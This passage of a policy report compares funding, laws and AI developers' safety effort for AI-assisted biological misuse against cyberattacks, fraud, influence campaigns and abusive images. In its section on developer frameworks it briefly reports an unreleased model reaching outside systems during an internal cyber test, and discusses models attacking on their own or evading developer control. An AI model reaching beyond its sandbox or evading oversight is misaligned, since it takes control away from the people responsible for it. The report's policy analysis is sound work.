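These bodies would struggle to pay for their own protection, which large companies already buy. Credits are probably more useful to them than to a biology laboratory. A small water utility has nobody to find and fix the security flaws in its software, and current models do that work well. A model can suggest a vaccine, but people still have to make, test and store it.

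OpenAI's billion is only part of AI developers' support for cyber defenders, since Anthropic and others also give them access to models. It is also small compared with public budgets. US civilian departments have about $12.5bn for cybersecurity in fiscal 2026, and the White House has requested $12.2bn for 2027, as FedScoop reported. Much of this presumably protects the departments' own computers. These figures exclude the Pentagon, which requested $66.1bn for all information technology in fiscal 2026.

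The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for protecting everyone else, and it is much smaller. It helps hospitals, utilities and local governments. Its budget was about $3bn when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) describes a bill that would lower this to $2.6bn for fiscal 2026.

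### Proposed American cuts

CISA has since lost roughly a third of its staff, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House's proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut another $707m, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. That is about 27% of $2.6bn. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the proposal could lead to 900 more layoffs. These cuts might suggest that Washington has lost interest in cyber defence and that biosecurity is comparatively safe.

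The same proposal would also cut biodefence. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes $3.3bn for the agency, $355m (about a tenth) less than the year before. BARDA's budget would fall from $1.05bn to $654m. About $105m of that drop is salaries moving to another line, so the real cut is roughly 28%, almost the same as CISA's. Project BioShield, which buys new countermeasures for the national stockpile, would lose $125m. The proposal would also end a $240m programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, and the Medical Reserve Corps, which organises more than 260,000 volunteers. One line would rise by $317m to make more of the country's essential medicines at home, which may be worthwhile but has little to do with AI misuse.

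The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which watches for outbreaks, would appear to lose the most. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the CDC's core funding at $9.2bn in fiscal 2026 and $5.5bn in the proposal. But the administration also wants to move several programmes elsewhere. The CDC's own budget table presumably leaves those programmes out, since it compares the request with $6.7bn for 2026, a loss of $1.2bn. In the same table, a $25m reserve for rapid response to infectious disease falls to zero. The reserve is tiny, but it is more directly about sudden outbreaks than most of what the CDC does.

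The administration's budget proposals suggest that it would apparently like to spend less on both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but Congress often departs from what presidents propose. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for about $2.5bn for BARDA's programmes and the national stockpile together, and Congress provided about $3.2bn. Congress also cut CISA by less than the White House had proposed. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reported in June 2026 that a draft bill in the House of Representatives would give CISA $2.4bn for 2027, which Democrats calculate as a $250m cut, much smaller than the one the White House proposed.

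### Fraud, influence campaigns and abusive images

Police handle much of the public response to fraud and abusive imagery, but their budgets are rarely divided by AI risk. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, lists $11.5bn for the FBI to investigate gangs, financial fraud, child predators, foreign spies and terrorists. The total doesn't show how much would go to cases involving cloned voices and fake nudes. It could be very little, or it could be $1bn, which may be more than all philanthropic funding for biosecurity. Some of the FBI's terrorism work is also biosecurity, so the $11.5bn includes money for both sides of the comparison.

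The House draft would also give $5m to the Cyber Crime Center, part of the investigations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This item is smaller and more clearly labelled, but cyber crime includes far more than crime with AI, and the centre may have other funding beyond this special allocation.

The nearest public figure for spending against influence campaigns is the $39.6m for election security in CISA's 2026 budget. It pays for advisers in each region and for a centre through which election offices warn each other of threats. The Trump administration had ended its support for that centre the year before. The $39.6m is an imperfect measure because it includes work to keep hackers out of voter rolls and misses influence campaigns that run between elections or concern subjects other than voting. House Democrats complained that the draft for 2027 would limit the government's ability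 to counter foreign propaganda.

Banks also pay for their own fraud checks, and social networks pay people to remove fake accounts and illegal pictures. Counting only government and foundation money would make fraud look badly neglected, when it may be one of the better-funded problems. Fake nudes of schoolchildren don't cost companies money as directly as fraud does.

### Funds for several AI risks at once

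Some of the largest new funding for AI risk is not broken down between biology and other risks. One example is AI Resilience, a programme run by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) listed the programme's first areas as children and young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) later added cyber defence and reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130m in grants across the four areas. An equal split would give each about $33m, but the post does not state how much each will receive. On 1 October 2026, the foundation's home page still listed that post as the programme's latest news.

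The $130m is part of a plan to spend at least $1bn in a year, most of which may go to other things, such as research on Alzheimer's disease and help for workers whose jobs change. The foundation's longer-term promise of $25bn also covers curing diseases and resilience. Neither sum is a budget for AI safety. This $1bn is separate from the $1bn the company pledged to cyber defence.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is also part of a package of more than £600m for AI security. Another £120m of the package goes to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models for several kinds of dangerous abilities, including biological ones. Stan also mentions a separate offer from the chipmaker Nvidia of $250m in computing power for British research on AI safety. In a total for AI safety, adding the lab's funding to the package would count it twice, and including Nvidia's offer would combine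 cash with computing power.

### Which comparisons hold

The table lists the main sums. "Whole field" means money that addresses a threat whether or not AI is involved. "Mixed" means money that covers both AI misuse and other aims, or that covers several risks.

| Where the money goes | Sum | Year | Cash or in kind | For AI misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | | |
| World, all biosecurity | about $130bn a year | 2024 estimate | Cash | Whole field |
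| US government, broad count | $24.3bn | 2023 | Cash | Whole field |
| US government, budget office's count | $11bn requested | Fiscal 2023 | Cash | Whole field |
| US medical countermeasures | $6.7bn | Fiscal 2025 | Cash | Mixed |
| Foundations, all biosecurity | about $1bn a year | 2024 estimate | Cash | Whole field |
| Coefficient Giving | over $100m | 2026 | Cash | Mixed |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, government | £100m | Announced 2026 | Cash | Mixed |
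| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, companies | up to £200m | Announced 2026 | In kind | Mixed |
| Hewlett Foundation grant | $3.4m | 2026 | Cash | AI misuse |
| **Cyber** | | | | |
| US civilian departments | $12.5bn | Fiscal 2026 | Cash | Whole field |
| CISA, part of the line above | $2.6bn | Fiscal 2026 | Cash | Whole field |
| OpenAI's pledge to defenders | $1bn | Announced 2026 | Mostly in kind | Mixed |
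| **Other and combined** | | | | |
| Election security at CISA | $39.6m | Fiscal 2026 | Cash | Whole field |
| FBI, all work | $11.5bn proposed | Fiscal 2027 | Cash | Mixed |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | over $130m | 2026 | Grants | Mixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120m | Announced 2026 | Cash | Mixed |

Only the smallest sum goes entirely to AI misuse, so we can't strictly compare funding for AI-assisted biology with funding for AI-assisted hacking. The usable comparisons are between sums that cover a similarly broad range of work, preferably from the same source.

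OpenAI's two pledges are the easiest to compare, because one company made both in the same autumn, mostly as credits and access. At $1.35 to the pound, its £100m for the British lab is worth about $135m, so its $1bn pledge to cyber defenders is roughly seven times as large. Adding Anthropic's £100m to the biological side brings the ratio below four, but that leaves out Anthropic's help for cyber defenders. The cyber pledge is also shared among a great many utilities, banks and town halls, while the lab is a single institution, and OpenAI's unpriced access for American biodefence would add something to the biological figure. These differences are unlikely to account for a sevenfold gap, so biology does get less in this one developer's pledges.

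The American government, by contrast, budgets between 0.9 and 2 times as much for biodefence as for civilian cybersecurity, depending on what counts as biodefence. The comparison is imperfect because the years don't match and the cyber figure excludes the Pentagon, which the broader biodefence count includes. Correcting for this could easily show that cyber gets more, but it could hardly reveal a gap of ten or a hundred to one, which is what people usually have in mind when they call a problem neglected. The proposed cuts to BARDA and CISA are nearly equal in proportion, so they don't suggest that officials favour one field over the other either.

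The British government's own £100m for the lab is about a sixth of the AI security package and nearly as much as the AI Security Institute receives for all the risks it studies. Biology is therefore a significant part of the package, whatever the rest of it contains.

Counting private spending would shift the total towards cyber, probably by a lot. Companies buy firewalls to protect themselves, while ASPR has to plan its stockpile around products with no commercial market. Worldwide, more money almost certainly goes to cyber defence than to defence against deliberate biological attack. But ministries and foundations can't redirect that private money, so the total is less informative than it seems.

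The most dramatic spending comparisons are accurate but misleading, because the budgets differ so much in scope. Coefficient Giving's $100m is less than a hundredth of the $12.5bn that American departments spend on cybersecurity, but it is one foundation's spending on the worst outbreaks, while the $12.5bn covers several departments' spending on every kind of intrusion. The world's $130bn for biosecurity is fifty times the budget of CISA, a single American agency, but it includes every vaccine programme in the world. Comparisons with fraud and abusive images are no better at present, because nobody can separate the relevant spending from the rest of a police budget or a bank's accounts.

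Supporters of the premise that less is being done about biology usually state it too broadly. It holds for OpenAI's pledges and very probably for private money, but public budgets give it little support. There may be a better case that prevention is neglected within the biodefence budget. If the old shares of 12% and 2% are still roughly right, a government can spend $11bn a year on biodefence and put only a few hundred million of it into stopping attacks before they happen. By the formula for marginal value, an extra dollar would do the most good in prevention, provided that prevention can be made to work.

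## What laws and governments require for each risk

Strict laws could make up for low spending on prevention, but some critics complain that legislators keep mentioning biology in AI laws while doing little about the physical things an attacker would need, such as custom DNA. RAND made a similar argument in August 2026. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that there was already considerable debate about overseeing the leading AI companies, and that RAND also asked for controls on materials, biological datasets and specialised tools.

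AI laws specifically mention biological risks, but they usually mention cyberattacks too. Most of the world's DNA suppliers have no legal duty to check their orders, but for more than twenty years American laboratories have needed federal registration to keep the most dangerous pathogens.

### Biology and cyber in AI law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how and requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

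That list groups biological weapons with three other kinds of weapon and lists cyber separately. Large influence campaigns come under manipulation. Fraud and abusive images aren't among the four categories.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both focus on catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) summarises these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage. SB 53 adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evades the control of its developer or user.

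SB 53's wording covers biological misuse slightly more broadly than cyberattacks. It applies when a chatbot gives a terrorist expert help with a virus, even if a person is in charge throughout. The clause on cyberattacks seems to exclude an attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step, however much damage the attack causes.

The single-incident rule also excludes nearly all fraud. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 of 859,532 complaints of internet crime and $16.6bn in reported losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. Voice cloning could double that total without causing one catastrophe as California defines it. A fake nude picture of a pupil is even further from the definition. Legislators wrote these acts for rare disasters and deal with fraud and abusive images in other laws, so the omission is weak evidence of how seriously they take those harms.

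The two acts' requirements are fairly modest. A large developer has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan and report serious incidents to the state. California can fine it up to $1m per violation. Neither act sets a level of biological or cyber ability at which a developer must hold a model back, and setting one for biology would be hard at present. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm. They illustrated the method for cyber with provisional numbers, but found the evidence on biology too thin to support any.

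*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes American safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary and finds no comprehensive federal regime for outside audits, incident reports or orders to stop a release. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write that developers voluntarily consult federal officials about dangerous abilities, and note growing calls for a compulsory review.

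The laws that name biology also don't cover most biological AI tools. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, but specialised biological models generally need far less. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Legislators have given a good deal of attention to chatbots that might help with biology, but very little to the biological designs that specialised models might produce.

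### Abusive images, fraud and influence campaigns

Rules on abusive images are more direct. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, social networks and similar sites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU also targets the software used to make them. An amendment to the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, and the ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

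Sharing a fake nude of a classmate is now a crime, there is a legal deadline for removing the image, and Europe bans the apps that make such images. The police may still not act, but on paper these protections are stronger than anything in AI law on biology. One reason is that nudification apps have hardly any legitimate use, so banning them does society almost no harm. A model that designs proteins may help to cure a disease, so a similar ban on it would not be sensible.

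Fraud was illegal long before AI, and most of the law applies equally to a cloned voice and a forged letter. Regulators have mainly closed loopholes. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent. Since October 2024 Britain has required banks and other payment firms to repay most people tricked by fraudsters into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious payments without officials having to specify how.

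Influence campaigns are harder to legislate against because they consist mostly of lawful speech. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to label them, with some exceptions. In the United States, the states have passed most of the laws. More than two dozen have laws on deepfakes in elections, but the constitutional protection of free speech limits how far they can go, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban.

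### Duties on cyber defenders

Breaking into a computer is a crime almost everywhere, as is making a biological weapon. But cyber law also puts more duties on potential targets. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, power companies, banks and others in 18 sectors to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents quickly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers makers of software and connected devices, who must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and, from December 2027, meet security standards before selling a product.

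The United States relies more on reporting. An act of 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious incidents and ransom payments, though it works through a rule that CISA has to write, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. One company's report can warn others about the same intruder within days. Biology has very few attacks to report, so the closest equivalents are a stolen sample and a suspicious DNA order. The deadlines for several of these duties compare as follows:

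| Who has the duty | What they must do | Deadline | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer, California | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | SB 53 |
| AI developer, New York | Report a safety incident | 72 hours | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| AI developer, EU | Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Code of practice |
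| Essential service, EU | Report a significant cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | NIS2 |
| Software maker, EU | Report a flaw under attack | 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Critical infrastructure, US | Report a cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | Act of 2022, through CISA's rule |
| Social network, US | Remove an intimate image on request | 48 hours | Take It Down Act |
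| Laboratory with a listed pathogen, US | Report theft or loss | Immediately | Select agent rules |
| DNA supplier to federally funded buyers, US | Report a suspicious order | Still to be set | White House policy of November 2026 |

Hackers target biotechnology companies. A bipartisan bill proposed in September 2026 would direct CISA to strengthen the protection of biotech firms and sensitive genetic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*). The industry has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own, so the sponsors think it needs a special law.

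### The state of DNA screening

Makers of custom DNA began screening orders in the 2000s, before any government required it. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and verifies that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private firms developed the screening software first and the American government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010.

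In April 2024 the Biden administration tied federal funding to the guidance. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone receiving federal funding for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that met the government's conditions. Suppliers would at first screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A stricter stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50.

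Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research interrupted this plan. It directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, in a passage Rutgers reproduced for its researchers. The order also restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Both parts took much longer than planned, and the White House issued its policy on risky research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy rules out some research as too risky, calls for all of biomedicine to monitor risks, and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable.

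The new US screening policy, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with an approved system and report any orders it flags. Benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

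The main improvement on the 2024 framework is that the government will check suppliers' screening, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a year after the stricter stage of the old framework would have begun. NIST's duties also depend on whether it gets funding for them.

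*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what biosecurity experts told *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but found some key terms vague and hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that screening synthetic DNA doesn't block other ways of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. She would also put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

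The biggest gap in coverage is the private market. NSTM-6 applies only as a condition of federal grants, so it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That estimate covers legitimate research, and the exempt share is probably much larger among the people the policy is meant to stop, because a lone attacker is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. The rule helps against such a person only if suppliers find it simpler to screen everybody than to run two systems. Many large suppliers already screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start.

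### Bills and foreign rules

ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded research and to put the funding conditions into law. A law would also last longer than NSTM-6, which a future president can rewrite as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 framework.

Congress has many proposals on biosecurity and AI. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), covers them in an appendix of about fifteen pages. The furthest-reaching proposal on DNA is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American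 customers, with audits and mock attacks to test compliance. It would also order a review of the government's scattered powers over biosecurity. A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop technical standards.

The House also has a bipartisan screening bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the House and Senate sponsors to agree on one text early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

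The politics of compulsory screening for nucleic acid synthesis are unusually favourable. In June 2026 researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of compulsory screening and record-keeping. The large American suppliers also support a law, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that a law could entrench those suppliers at the expense of small ones. They list 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But this attention has created few legal duties. The 18 actions are executive orders, strategies, letters, reports, guidance and bills, and the only statute on their American list is a 2022 Californian law concerning the state's public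 universities.

Other governments have done less or are still deliberating. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require anyone selling sequences of concern or benchtop machines in the EU, including sellers based abroad, to screen. Violators could be fined up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. If it passes in that form, the EU will have a rule that covers both private and public buyers, which the United States lacks. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

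*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That figure overstates the gap in screening, because a few large companies handle much of the trade and some small ones may screen without advertising it, but an attacker needs only one willing seller.

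American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering all of these purchases could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would screen to keep their American customers.

### What older laws already cover

The contrary view is that biology hardly needs new law, because governments have regulated pathogens and weapons for decades. Much of the legal support for this view comes from *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention has 188 member states and prohibits biological agents kept for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus built from DNA ordered from a supplier as well as one grown from a stored sample. Its members must also take the measures needed to prevent such weapons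 on their territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every UN member to control the production, use, storage and transfer of biological agents. The International Health Regulations require countries to build the capacity to prevent outbreaks of any origin.

Export law is more concrete. The 42 members of the Australia Group, which co-ordinates export controls between governments, keep a common list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including their genetic material and synthetic copies of it. A supplier in one of these countries needs a licence to send a listed sequence abroad. It has to examine the sequence to know whether it needs one, so Berman concludes that exporters there already have to screen in practice.

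US controls on the physical side of biology are among the strictest for any of these misuse risks. The select agent rules require laboratories that hold listed pathogens to register with the government, and the FBI vets the people who handle those pathogens. Developing a biological weapon can bring a life sentence. Cyber has no equivalent of the select agent rules, and nobody needs federal clearance to own a computer or study software flaws.

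Berman nevertheless argues for more law. The treaties bind governments, but few governments have turned them into duties for companies that sell DNA. Berman thinks this failure may breach the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the convention's members could make this clear at a review conference without negotiating a new treaty. But the convention has no inspectors, so a government that ignored such a statement would risk little more than criticism. Export controls don't apply to sales within a country, and lists of known pathogens don't cover harmful sequences designed from scratch with a biological AI tool.

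The fear of lawsuits also wouldn't do much to make suppliers careful. A victim would have to trace the DNA to its seller, and courts are often reluctant to blame a seller for a crime someone else chose to commit. Berman adds that the damages from a catastrophe would exceed most companies' assets, so a bankrupt supplier would pay only a fraction of the damages.

Governments are understandably hesitant to require screening, because it costs money and a country that acts alone may push orders to suppliers abroad. FAS's *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch. But it finds that governments lack the capacity to enforce these controls as the technical barriers fall. The Belfer Center also wants a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with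 checks on each buyer.

The complaint about physical steps is therefore too broad. The law strictly regulates keeping a known pathogen but only weakly regulates ordering the DNA for one, and it is weakest for sequences that appear on no list. Legislators haven't neglected biology compared with fraud or influence campaigns, which they mostly cover with general laws. The comparison with cyber is closer. European law already imposes duties on operators of essential services and has begun to do so for software makers, whereas a privately funded buyer in the United States or Britain can still order custom DNA from a company with no legal duty to ask what it is for.

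## How developers and researchers divide their effort

The leading AI developers block many questions about dangerous pathogens, even though the law leaves most of the details of their safeguards to them. For years, their written rules put biology first. In 2026 their testing covered cyber risks nearly as much as biological ones, and OpenAI took stricter precautions against cyber risks than it had against biological ones. Fraud and abusive images hardly appear in the developers' written rules.

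### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it catalogued in 2025. Anterola and colleagues cite that count and compare how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds. The table below paraphrases these thresholds, using Anthropic's later text from July 2026.

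| Developer and date of text | Known biological or chemical weapons | Novel weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Replacing a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people | High: automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: breaking into many hardened systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
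| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None published | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |

Meta's framework of February 2025 also covered both fields, as did one that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in China that July.

The three thresholds for known weapons are close in meaning. Anterola and colleagues think a common version would be easier to write here than elsewhere, though they trust a shared measurement more than similar wording. But the developers don't all use the same baseline. OpenAI asks how much its model adds to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's example of a baseline, in its threshold for novel weapons, is a world with only the best models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross either threshold even if it can do nothing that last year's model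 couldn't. For cyberattacks, OpenAI sets no baseline and considers only what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no cyber threshold. The 2025 version listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In written policy, this is the clearest case of a developer favouring biology over cybersecurity.

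In April 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High for cyber and responded with extra safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had no threshold that applied, but it withheld the model from general release, which was a bigger step than OpenAI took. Anterola and colleagues present the two releases as a case for common thresholds. Their argument has merit, since a company can drop a voluntary precaution more easily than a published one, but the same case shows that a developer can take a risk seriously without having a threshold for it.

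Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to a second set of rules, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework presumably covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, since the European code of practice does.

Developers can also change their written thresholds. Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's upper biological threshold if it could significantly help attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In April the company conceded that many models already did this if the words were read literally, and said that the wording did not match the risk it had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May. A model now reaches it only if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in work on a weapon whose consequences could equal or exceed those of Covid-19.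 The new threshold is clearer but harder to reach, and outsiders may reasonably be suspicious when a company changes a threshold that its models had arguably crossed.

### What follows when a model crosses one

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as good as those it introduced in 2025, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. For novel weapons, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of biological work and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It also recommends that every developer guard its models against well-resourced thieves, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It reasons that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the least careful companies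 might set the pace.

OpenAI has taken its strictest precautions so far in response to cyber risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its coming Astra model. Eleven days later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and was preparing a new version of its framework. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, rates it Critical for cyber and High for biology. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and used software tools to monitor all its work, including work inside the company.

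Some of the work on cyber is about controlling AI rather than preventing misuse. OpenAI feared both that a hacker would direct the model and that the model would attack something on its own, and the same measures address both dangers. A chatbot that can hack needs only a network connection to attack on its own, whereas one that knows virology can't grow a virus by itself. Counting all the work on cyber as work on misuse would therefore make biology look more neglected than it is.

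Other kinds of misuse get much less attention in the frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, which don't include fraud, influence campaigns or abusive images. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but removed it in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Developers mostly handle everyday misuse through their terms of use. That is reasonable for documents about catastrophes, but it means there is no published level of ability at which a developer must do more about fraud.

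### Tests in two system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 came out two days apart, so comparing them is fair. The table counts tests of what each model can do.

| Kind of misuse | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 8 automated tests, plus 2 that OpenAI is retiring | 5 automated tests and 2 kinds of exercise with people |
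| Cyberattacks | 6 automated tests, plus attacks led by experts | 4 tests |
| Influence campaigns | None under its framework | 1 test |

Biology leads narrowly in both cards, but the order can reverse depending on what is counted. The four question sets that OpenAI uses for its High biological threshold contain 646 questions, while its four public cyber benchmarks contain 1,355 challenges. Anthropic's card has about 16 pages on chemical and biological testing, 14 on cyber and its safeguards, and two on influence campaigns.

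A biological test usually takes more human work than a cyber test, however. For one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans. For another test, it compared the model with 57 people who had attempted the same design problem for Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark, the target computer holds a hidden code that a model can retrieve only by breaking in, and a second AI checks that the model used the intended flaw. Computers can run hundreds of these challenges with little human help. Equal numbers of tests therefore probably mean developers spend more expert time on biology.

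Chemical weapons get far less attention than biological ones. All eight of OpenAI's current tests in the joint biological and chemical category are biological, because the company considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic asked chemists to try to get weapons advice from its model, but its automated tests are about biology too.

These two companies test for biological misuse at least as much as for cyber misuse, and far more than for influence campaigns, so it isn't true that they do less about biological misuse. The amount of testing doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

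### Why more tests need not mean more protection

Capability tests show what a model could do for an attacker, and testers often run them on a version without safeguards. The number of tests a developer runs doesn't show how well it protects the released model, because a developer could test extensively and release the model without safeguards, or skip testing and block every dangerous topic as a precaution.

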